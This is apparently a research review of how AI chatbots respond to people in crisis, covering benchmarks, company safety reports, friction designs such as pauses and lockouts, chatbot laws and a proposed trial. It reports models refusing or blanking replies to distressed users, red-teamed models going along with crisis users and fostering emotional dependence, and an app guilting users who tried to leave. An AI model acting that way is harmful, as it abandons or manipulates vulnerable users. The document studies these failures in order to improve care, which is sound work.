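Muse Spark 1.2 also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, and within the same conversation longer replies tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43). When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or making a safety plan makes a reply longer.

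A calm adult would need about three minutes to read 747 words. Ana might stop after the second paragraph. The rubric doesn't generally reward brevity, so training models to do well on this benchmark could make them worse for the people the benchmark describes. Short replies can still include the right resources. The shortest quarter of replies missed a resource step in 36.5% of recognised crises, compared with 33.7% for the longest quarter.

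Another concern is that a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrote the first drafts of the rubrics from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own, so the finished rubrics largely reflect their judgement. However, the seven kinds of criteria came from the draft, and a clinician working without one might have chosen others, such as whether the reply is short enough to read.

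Clinicians prepared the reference answers, which scored 98.7%, mostly from AI drafts and with the rubric in front of them, whereas the models never saw it. The score therefore shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria, but not how well a counsellor would do when answering Ana unprepared at 2 a.m., which would be the fairer comparison.

It is also unclear how closely the scores match clinicians' judgments of whole replies. During the checks, the clinicians said whether they would send each final reply. Replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for the others. This difference is modest, and the clinicians barely agreed on which replies to send (0.05 on the scale where 0 is chance). A lead of two or three points over another model therefore means very little. The difference between the scores for avoiding harm and for offering steps to reduce distress is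 much larger and harder to dismiss.

Models scored 68.5% on conversations with several messages and 74.2% on those with one. This could mean that models get worse as a conversation continues, but the longer conversations may have been harder or had more demanding rubrics. Rein and colleagues tried to find out by having clinicians rate every reply, but dropped the ratings because the clinicians agreed so little (0.03).

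### Two studies of older models

Judd and colleagues argue against withdrawing from a conversation, based partly on tests of a single open model, OLMo-2-32b, in July 2025. Forty-three therapists and trainees played clients who disclosed one risk factor for suicide after another, and labelled 829 of the model's replies. Only 14% of these replies invited the client to keep talking. An invitation was 16% as likely by the seventh message as after the first, although the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk.

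That finding shouldn't be applied to current assistants. Most of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested in 2026 readily offered to keep talking, so the opposite worry, that a chatbot replaces other support, fits current products better.

The other older study, *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al.), was first released in September 2025. It tested five models on 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets, given one at a time. Another model rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. These averages understate how often replies to people in crisis were harmful, because about 60% of the messages showed no crisis. For messages about self-harm, 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies were harmful.

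Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models often missed indirect signs of danger, such as a seemingly factual question about injury. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, often gave a stock apology and said that it couldn't provide the help the person needed. GPT-5 nano, released about a year later, did considerably better and was more likely to offer specific resources and simple calming techniques. Both models are now old.

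All three studies offer some evidence that models handle self-harm without suicidal intent especially badly. This topic had the lowest average score of the 23 in DistressBench, 62.8%, although only 20 conversations covered it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found the most harmful or inappropriate replies in their self-harm category. In the study by Judd and colleagues, mentioning past self-injury drew the fewest invitations to continue, about 5%, though the difference from other risk factors could have been chance. Ana wants to hurt herself and hasn't said that she wants to die, so hers may be one of the situations that models handle worst.

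### What the companies report

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety test in a set of difficult conversations. The new model improved markedly on a group of self-harm tests in which no single message reveals the user's intention, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. It also improved on self-harm and emotional reliance in tests for users under 18.

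These tests suit Ana's case well because her messages leave out so much. But the main measure for the difficult conversations is whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policies. This is closest to DistressBench's measure of avoiding harm, on which the median model already scores 94.5%. A model could improve on it without getting better at helping someone through the next ten minutes. OpenAI also chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

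Scores of this kind can rise sharply within weeks and then slip in the next release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced separate tests for mental health and emotional reliance in October 2025. According to figures OpenAI published the following month, acceptable replies on the mental health test rose from 25% for the August version of ChatGPT's default model to 94% for the October version. The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 88%.

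In June 2026, Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model, had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its app adds before every conversation. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled longer conversations about as well as the model before it, but wrote replies that were too long and detailed in some conversations about reducing harm. In its September card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than with its other recent models, but little change over several messages. The app's system prompt again improved the results. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had announced the successors to both.

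The same model can respond differently in the company's app and through the API, the connection that developers and most researchers use. Rein and colleagues tested models with only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, so their score of 71.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 may be too low for Claude's own app but about right for another company's product built on the same model.

Independent tests also cover Google's models. In DistressBench, three Gemini models scored between 66.9% and 68.9%, slightly below the median. Transluce, a research organisation, published a much larger evaluation in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The conversations averaged around 20 messages, counting both sides. Newer models were much better at responding to people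 in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled when the subject came up in fiction or roleplay. Transluce also had special access that let it compare the companies' apps with their APIs, which makes its tests closer to what Ana would see.

### Anger, panic and pressure

Very few tests vary how emotionally aroused the user is. DistressBench includes 37 conversations about uncontrolled anger, 38 in which distress escalates and 21 about impulsivity. But the clinicians wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the model's replies can't change how the user behaves later in the conversation. The test therefore can't reward a reply that would have calmed a real person, or penalise one that would have made things worse. The AI judges' verdicts also matched the clinicians' least well on longer conversations with angry users under 18.

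Testing incidentally showed that Claude Fable 5 sometimes returned an empty reply because a filter had blocked its response. This happened in 34.2% of attempts at the escalating conversations and 15.3% of those about uncontrolled anger, but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. For someone already losing control, an empty reply is harsher than an ordinary refusal because it contains no explanation or phone number.

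Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter reacted to agitation rather than danger. That is plausible, but the results don't fit it perfectly. Across all topics, conversations went blank far more often when the user was planning harm (17.8%) than when the user was only thinking about it (2.4%). Perhaps the filter was meant to detect threats against other people, which are easy to confuse with rage. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and people using Claude's own app may never encounter it.

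The filter also distorts the comparison between versions. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher overall score than Fable 5 because it returned blank replies less often (1.7% of attempts against 7.5%). On the conversations that both versions answered, the newer one did slightly worse (72.6% against 74.9%).

Evidence on panic comes mainly from Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, whose categories included anxiety crises. Most of the models did best on these messages and on those about drug or alcohol problems. However, when one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time, so some of the messages may have expressed ordinary worry, which is easier to answer well. The models also saw only one message per conversation, so the study didn't test how they would respond if the person wrote back two minutes later, still panicking.

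Other tests put pressure on models through longer conversations. Nepal and colleagues did this with repeated refusals, but their simulated user followed a script. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers deliberately tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fail, and succeeded in 18. In 15 conversations the model went along with the user too readily in a crisis, and in ten it encouraged emotional dependence. These conversations show that a determined person can cause such failures in one small model, but they are weak evidence of how often the failures happen to ordinary users.

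OpenAI has also tested longer conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, describes an evaluation of up to 40 turns in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies about suicide and self-harm as the conversation grew. The October version stayed more stable. Conversation length doesn't measure a user's arousal, however, because someone can talk quietly for three hours or send six furious messages in a minute.

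None of these tests keeps the facts the same and changes only how agitated the user is. Researchers could do this with Ben's email by writing three versions of his request, all with the same manager, lost promotion and weak evidence of fraud. Ben is calm in the first version and furious in the second. In the third, he is furious and also repeats the demand every few seconds. If a model questioned the accusation in the first version but wrote it without question in the third, pressure would be weakening its judgement when Ben's own was at its worst. If the model stopped replying in the third version, that would be a different fault and would need a different remedy.

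A more ambitious test would use a simulated Ben whose anger rises or falls depending on the reply. But without data from real people, its designers would have to guess which replies make him angrier. DistressBench doesn't help here, because it covers only suicide and self-harm. None of the evaluations described here covers Ben's problem, an irreversible act in anger by someone who is in no danger of hurting himself.

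### Why a transcript can't show that someone calmed down

Suppose Ana writes, "ok, thanks, going to bed now" at 3 a.m. She may be calmer, or she may be just as desperate but too tired to type. She may also have decided to hurt herself and want the questions to stop. The transcript is the same in each case, and any judge, human or AI, would probably credit the assistant with ending the conversation well.

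Morrin and colleagues argued in April 2026 that this problem affects every evaluation that scores only text. Two people can type similar words when one is agitated and the other is calm. Psychiatrists know that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while others whose speech sounds alarming are no danger to anyone. A better judge wouldn't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the transcript.

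One proposal is to ask participants, after a short conversation, how activated they feel, how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they would consider contrary evidence, and how strongly they want to continue the conversation. Researchers could then track how participants slept that night and what they did afterwards, including whether they took up any support the chatbot had suggested.

These measures can give conflicting results, so researchers need more than one. Ben might finish a long conversation much less angry but more certain that his manager committed fraud, because the assistant agreed with him throughout. Measured by arousal alone, the conversation would look like a success, even though he might then calmly send the accusation at nine in the morning.

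The urge to continue is the hardest to interpret. If Ana wants to keep talking at 3 a.m., the conversation may be keeping her safe, or she may be unable to stop repeating the same question about her partner. If her arousal ratings fall over the hour while she keeps typing, the conversation is more likely to be helping than if they stay at nine.

Morrin and colleagues also want researchers to track these changes throughout a conversation, since a single score at the end can't show when the conversation began to go wrong. DistressBench tried and failed to have clinicians rate each reply, which shows how hard this tracking is from text alone. Asking users for a quick rating every few minutes might work better, but it would interrupt the conversation and might affect how they feel.

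Any such study would need a comparison group, since many people would feel somewhat better an hour later anyway. It would also lose some of the people who matter most, because those who close the app in a rage won't stay to rate their anger.

To learn what happens to these users, Morrin and colleagues suggest inviting people to donate their transcripts and, with their consent, linking these to health records of admissions and self-harm. They also suggest supervised, low-risk experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as how readily the chatbot agrees and how it ends a conversation. Health records would still miss a great deal. If Ana hurt herself that night and treated the injury at home, no hospital would have a record of it, and her transcript would still end with her message that she was going to bed.

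## Which kinds of friction help and which backfire

Companies and lawmakers have added pauses and limits to chatbots without waiting for the kind of evidence Morrin and colleagues want. These measures are all designed friction, but they slow different things. Holding Ben's email until morning delays something he may regret, but closing Ana's chat only delays her help.

| Friction | Does it delay the act? | Does it delay help? | Where it exists now |
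|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter or slower replies | Barely | By seconds | Mostly a proposal |
| Guided wait in the chat | Yes, by minutes | No | Self-harm apps such as BlueIce |
| Message held until morning | Yes, by hours | No | Scheduled sending in email programs |
| Break reminder | No | Only if the user leaves | ChatGPT, and several laws |
| Session limit or lockout | Only if the act needs the assistant | Yes | Parental settings, and a Californian law from July 2027 |
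| Scheduled check-in | No | No, it adds help later | Follow-up calls and postcards from hospitals |

### Shorter replies and guided waits

Shortening replies is the easiest change to make. In DistressBench, the median reply to a person in crisis was 320 words long. If Ana got two sentences and one question, she would have less to take in and would reply sooner.

Slowing replies down is riskier, because users can't tell a deliberate wait from a broken app. It is safer to follow the user's pace. For example, if someone sends six furious messages in a minute, the assistant can answer them all in one reply. This is a guess based on how high arousal affects attention, and no trial supports it.

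A guided wait puts more time between the urge and the act. Ni and Yang sketch how one might begin. When the system detects a risky message, it flags the message internally but lets the conversation continue. The assistant then says something like "Let's slow down for a moment so we can stay with this safely." It acknowledges the feeling, explains which rule may limit the conversation, and offers two to four choices, such as a grounding exercise or help planning a call to a helpline. Before finishing, it checks that the plan suits the user.

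Ana would have company throughout, so this delays the act without delaying help. The evidence for it is indirect. In one trial, for example, smokers who learned urge surfing smoked less, although their urges were no weaker.

### Pauses before an app opens or a post goes out

The best trials of short pauses come from products unrelated to crises. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) examines an app that makes people wait and take a breath before a social media app opens, then asks whether they still want to open it. Over six weeks, the study's 280 participants backed out of 36% of their attempts, and the number of attempts fell by 37%. They had chosen to use the pause, so we can't tell from these figures how people would react to one that a company imposed.

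In a separate experiment with 500 people, the researchers tested each part of the pause individually. The option to back out had the strongest effect and the delay also helped, but a message asking people to reflect did not.

This suggests that offering Ben an easy alternative to sending the email tonight matters more than warning him about acting in anger. The assistant could offer to save his notes and return to them at nine. He is also more likely to stick to a delay he has agreed to.

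Twitter tested a prompt much closer to his situation. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) studied people who were about to post something that software had judged offensive. They randomly assigned some to see a request to reconsider and the rest to see nothing. The prompted group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets. Of every 100 tweets that triggered the prompt, people sent 69 unchanged, revised 22 and cancelled 9.

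The 6% measures the effect better than the 31 tweets that people changed or dropped, because some people revise or delete a post without any prompt. The effect is small, but the prompt took each user only a few seconds. An overnight hold gives anger much longer to fade, so it should help Ben more if he accepts it.

A delay is less effective when people can quickly get around it, as with waiting periods for guns, and Ben can get around this one on the same phone. The assistant therefore has to make waiting attractive. It could start on the list of dates and documents tonight, so that Ben has something useful while he waits.

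### When a break raises craving

Gambling companies have imposed breaks for years, hoping that players will cool off. In *Breaks in Play*, Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2016) tested this by randomly assigning 141 students playing computer blackjack to no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. The breaks increased the students' craving to keep playing, and the longer break increased it more. The researchers concluded that a break on its own may be counterproductive.

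Findings from real gambling are more mixed. In *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2022) varied the length of compulsory breaks for customers of Norway's state gambling company. After longer breaks, players stayed away longer than required but didn't clearly bet less when they returned. Craving may rise during a break and still fade before the person acts on it.

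A ten-minute lock with a countdown on Ana's screen would be much like the students' empty break. But the students craved the activity that the break interrupted, so the experiment suggests that a lock could make Ana more eager to chat. It doesn't show that her urge to hurt herself would grow. The result fits Hailey better, who kept asking ChatGPT about her boyfriend, because her urge was to ask again. A therapist who sets such a delay warns the patient that the urge may get worse at first and agrees with them on what to do meanwhile, while a countdown provides neither a warning nor a plan.

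### Break reminders

ChatGPT has shown break reminders in long sessions since 4 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). The reminder pictured on OpenAI's website reads "is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The user can return to the conversation with one tap, so the reminder doesn't delay a harmful act or access to help.

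OpenAI writes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But 9to5Mac reports that the company measures success by return visits, so someone who takes every suggested break but comes back every night would count as a success.

Several governments now require interruptions of this kind. California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers "companion chatbots", defined broadly enough to include some general assistants. New York's rule is in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares the laws of Oregon and Washington, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises China's.

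| Law | Who gets the interruption | What it is | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users of AI companions | A notice every three hours that they are not talking to a human | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | A break reminder and an AI notice every three hours | January 2026 |
| China | Users showing signs of dependence or addiction | A reminder of time spent, every two hours | July 2026 |
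| Oregon | Users the company has reason to believe are minors | A break reminder and an AI notice every three hours | January 2027 |
| Washington | Known minors, and users of services aimed at children | An AI notice every hour, with no break reminder | January 2027 |

If Ana were 16 and started typing at two, her first reminder under SB 243 would arrive three hours later, at five, and many severe spells of suicidal desire would have ended by then. OpenAI's own figures suggest that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for that long at a stretch. The Future of Privacy Forum also points out that SB 243 doesn't make clear what ends a "continuing" interaction, so a short break might restart the three hours.

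These reminders make more sense for curbing habits, such as losing whole evenings to a chatbot. The Reddit study described by UBC News proposes reminders that the bot isn't human for much the same reason. Late at night, the same notice might prompt Ana to text her friend, or it might just confirm that nobody is there. Companies could test this by comparing a bare notice with one that adds a question about whom she could contact.

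New York law requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Oregon's law goes further and requires "additional intervention" if the user remains distressed, but it doesn't define the term.

### Time limits and lockouts

California went beyond reminders with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

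The bill's text, published by CalMatters (2026), sets default limits for under-18s of one hour per session and two hours a day across a company's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits, through a linked account. They apply from July 2027. The older requirement for a reminder every three hours seems to lapse when the law takes effect in January 2027, so California may go six months without either requirement.

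For a 16-year-old in Ana's position, the session would end at about three in the morning. At least half of severe spells would still be under way then, by rough estimates from the phone surveys. The provision that sets the limits has no exception for a child in crisis. A teenager whose parents haven't linked an account can't get the limits changed, and may also have the fewest people to turn to at home.

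A separate part of the law requires a crisis protocol with a clear referral. If a company determines there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher describes alerting parents as a requirement, but in such an emergency the law lets companies provide the crisis line connection instead. The time limit may do less damage if that connection stays open after the chat closes.

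These limits could also affect adults. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. Ana, who is 24, could be locked out if the company behind her assistant chose the second option.

There is still a good argument for limiting long conversations, because the assistant may perform worse as they go on. Morrin and colleagues note that Microsoft temporarily capped sessions with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after finding that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone. They also cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in a single turn.

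If the model is what deteriorates as the conversation goes on, the product could open a fresh conversation instead of sending Ana away. It could carry over a short summary of what she has said about her safety and whom she might contact. A summary that left out a warning sign would be dangerous, so this needs testing too.

A company can also block its chatbot from discussing a subject. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teenagers, and directing the teenagers to expert resources. This prevents harmful replies on those subjects, but it also prevents useful ones and doesn't change the teenager's ability to act.

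A draft of China's rules kept the conversation open but required a human to take over when a user clearly raised self-harm, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Latham & Watkins' summary of the final rules doesn't mention this requirement. When a user shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If a life is at risk, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services, so they might not cover Ana's chat.

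New York's second chatbot law, signed in October 2026, instead bans 12 categories of unsafe feature for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Rules like these are meant to make each reply safer, which could protect a teenager from the start of a conversation as well as hours into it.

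### When support is cut off or withdrawn

Ni and Yang describe a post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot. An automated warning about trauma and self-harm then interrupted the conversation, leaving the user distressed, isolated and helpless. This is one anonymous account, and nobody can tell what would have happened if the chat had continued. But it shows that a safety system can interrupt people while they are describing the problems it is meant to detect.

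Like Ni and Yang, Morrin and colleagues draw a comparison with therapy. They cite research linking treatment that ends early, or against the patient's wishes, to poorer outcomes. Callers to crisis lines often improve while they are talking, and a dropped call can interrupt that. Patients who leave therapy early may have been doing badly already, so these findings don't prove that ending the session caused the harm. Morrin and colleagues accept that the findings don't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful either, but they ask companies to test how their products end conversations instead of assuming that stopping is safe.

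People can also lose a chatbot altogether. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the grief, anxiety or distress that may follow when a supportive service ends or changes. It cites users of the companion app Replika who felt loss and mourning after the app removed some intimate features. Kelly and colleagues call this "zombie AI" because the service was still running but, for these users, its character had gone.

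The loss of an AI service can be planned or unplanned, and announced or unannounced. A planned update can be as abrupt as a server failure for a user who gets no warning. Where there is time, one suggestion is to taper the support, review the skills the person has learned, and arrange other help before the end. People with recent crises or few alternatives would get a longer transition. China's rules already require advance notice where possible when a service closes.

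Kelly and colleagues say that most of these effects are hypotheses. A person who is distressed after losing a chatbot may be missing real help, going through something like withdrawal, or relapsing into an illness that the chatbot never treated. Some of the Reddit users described by UBC News felt anxious or upset when they tried to quit, and one reported chest pain when not chatting. Their distress is a reason to reduce use gradually, but it doesn't show that they were better off with unlimited use.

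Companies can also add friction to leaving. UBC News quotes a Character.AI pop-up warning people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared". The same pause that might help Ben reconsider an email works against someone who has made a sensible decision to leave. Washington's law restricts chatbots from discouraging minors from taking breaks, and China's requires that all users be able to leave easily.

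### A check-in the next morning

A scheduled check-in doesn't slow the conversation. The assistant might agree with Ana to send one message at ten the next morning, asking whether she is safe and whether she reached her friend. The check-in could also give her a reason to put off any decision until then. Hospitals have tried similar follow-up with calls, letters and postcards, and pooled trials showed a small reduction in repeat self-harm that could have been due to chance.

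The new laws make such check-ins harder to offer to teenagers. A check-in needs a notification and some memory of the night before, and Adam's Law requires both to be off by default, although its limits on memory exempt information necessary for a child's safety. It also requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. Washington restricts prompts that encourage minors to return for such support.

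Those rules address a real danger that check-ins will become a habit. Ni and Yang's scheme ends with the assistant telling the user what they can keep building on "when you come back", which could make an anxious person feel supported or lead them to expect another session with the chatbot. A check-in that asks about one agreed step and then ends is less likely to become a habit. It is unclear whether it would get Ana to see anyone.

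### An illustration of false alarms

A product has to identify people in danger before it can treat them differently. Suppose that 150 of 100,000 users (0.15%) are in danger. That rate is OpenAI's figure for explicit suicidal signs, which isn't a measure of the same thing but gives a realistic scale. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of the people in danger (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

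| | In danger | Not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 135 | 999 |
| No alarm | 15 | 98,851 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 alarms, or about 12%, are correct, so the detector wrongly flags about seven people for each person in danger it identifies.

Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. If the assistant asks directly about suicide and mentions a crisis line, a false alarm only briefly surprises the user. If the assistant ends the chat, it cuts off 999 people for no reason and the 135 in danger when they may need the conversation most.

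Under the opposite design, everyone faces a time limit except those the detector flags, so all 15 people it misses would be locked out. They would probably include people like Ana, who mention neither their history nor their intentions.

Raising specificity to 99.9% at the same sensitivity would help a great deal, making about 57% of the alarms correct. But in practice, making a detector less likely to raise an alarm usually means that it misses more people.

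From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous year. A company with this detector would report 1,134 referrals for every 100,000 users, mostly for people in no danger, and the total wouldn't show how many of the people referred contacted anyone.

### An illustration of when a pause helps

A pause can calm the people who wait and harm the people who give up. Let r0 be the risk of harm if the assistant replies immediately. With a pause, some people wait and come back, and their risk is rw. A share q of people leave, and their risk is rl. The average risk with the pause is then:

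(1 − q) × rw + q × rl

The pause helps only if this is lower than r0. When leaving is riskier than waiting, so that rl is above rw, rearranging gives:

q < (r0 − rw) / (rl − rw)

In an invented example, the risk of harm is 2% with an immediate reply, 1.5% for people who wait through a pause and 4% for those who leave. The pause lowers the average risk only if fewer than 20% of people leave (0.5 divided by 2.5). If 10% leave, the average falls to 1.75%. If 30% leave, it rises to 2.25%, even though most people are at lower risk than they would have been with an immediate reply.

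In the one sec study, people backed out of 36% of their attempts to open an app, which was the purpose of the pause. If a similar pause led 36% of people in acute distress to back out of a chat, these risks would make it harmful. A designer who used the screen-time app's measure would still count those exits as successes.

The limit also depends on how much waiting helps. If waiting lowers the risk only to 1.8%, the pause does harm once more than about 9% of people leave. If waiting doesn't lower the risk at all, the pause does harm if anyone leaves. But if those who leave are at no greater risk than people who get an immediate reply, perhaps because most of them wake a friend, a pause that helps those who wait does no harm on average, however many leave.

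The odds are more favourable in Ben's case, where the calculation uses the chance that he sends the accusation tonight instead of the risk of harm. Suppose that chance is 60% if the assistant writes the email, 20% if he accepts the delay, and 90% if he leaves angrily to write it himself. Holding the draft would then lower the overall chance as long as fewer than 57% of people like him left.

The people who leave may already have been in greater danger and had less patience as a result, so their 4% may not all be caused by the pause. It is therefore fairer to compare everyone who was offered a pause with everyone who wasn't than to compare those who left with those who stayed.

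### A trial without silence

A trial could estimate these quantities by randomly assigning people to different kinds of supportive reply, and never to silence or a locked screen.

Adults would sign up on a calm day, give consent, write a short safety plan and name someone they could contact. The first participants would be people who struggle with panic, anger or cravings and have no current suicidal intent. When one of them later opened the assistant in acute distress, the app would choose at random between three responses:

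- an ordinary supportive conversation
- the same support with a guided ten-minute wait, during which the assistant stays and answers
- the same support with early help in contacting a chosen person

When someone asks for help with an angry message, the assistant could also offer, at random, either to help finish it tonight or to work on it now and leave the decision about whether to send it until morning. In every group, any sign of danger would end the experiment for that night. The assistant would ask directly about suicide, and a clinician on duty would take over.

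Participants would rate their arousal and urge from 0 to 10 at the start, after ten minutes, after an hour and the next morning. The researchers would also record whether participants spoke to another person within two days, how they slept, whether they acted on the urge, and whether they regretted anything they had sent.

The researchers would need to track drop-out as carefully as the ratings, because it gives the value of q. They would count how many people in each group closed the app and didn't return within the hour, then contact them the next day by text or phone. Participants would agree to this in advance and receive the same payment whether or not they stayed. An independent board could stop the guided wait if it drove away many more people than ordinary conversation did.

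Measuring actual harm would take far more people. Detecting a fall in risk from 2% to 1.75% by the usual statistical standards would require more than 45,000 participants in each group. An early trial could estimate q and show whether urges fall, but it would leave rw and rl very uncertain. Running a larger trial, or including people at higher risk, would make sense only if those first results looked safe.

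Such a trial should not include a strict lockout, but Adam's Law will soon let researchers study one. From July 2027, many 17-year-olds in California will face time limits that end on their 18th birthday. Researchers could compare how often people call crisis lines or visit hospitals for self-harm just before and just after they turn 18. Other things also change at that age, so researchers would need to make the same comparison in a state without the limits.
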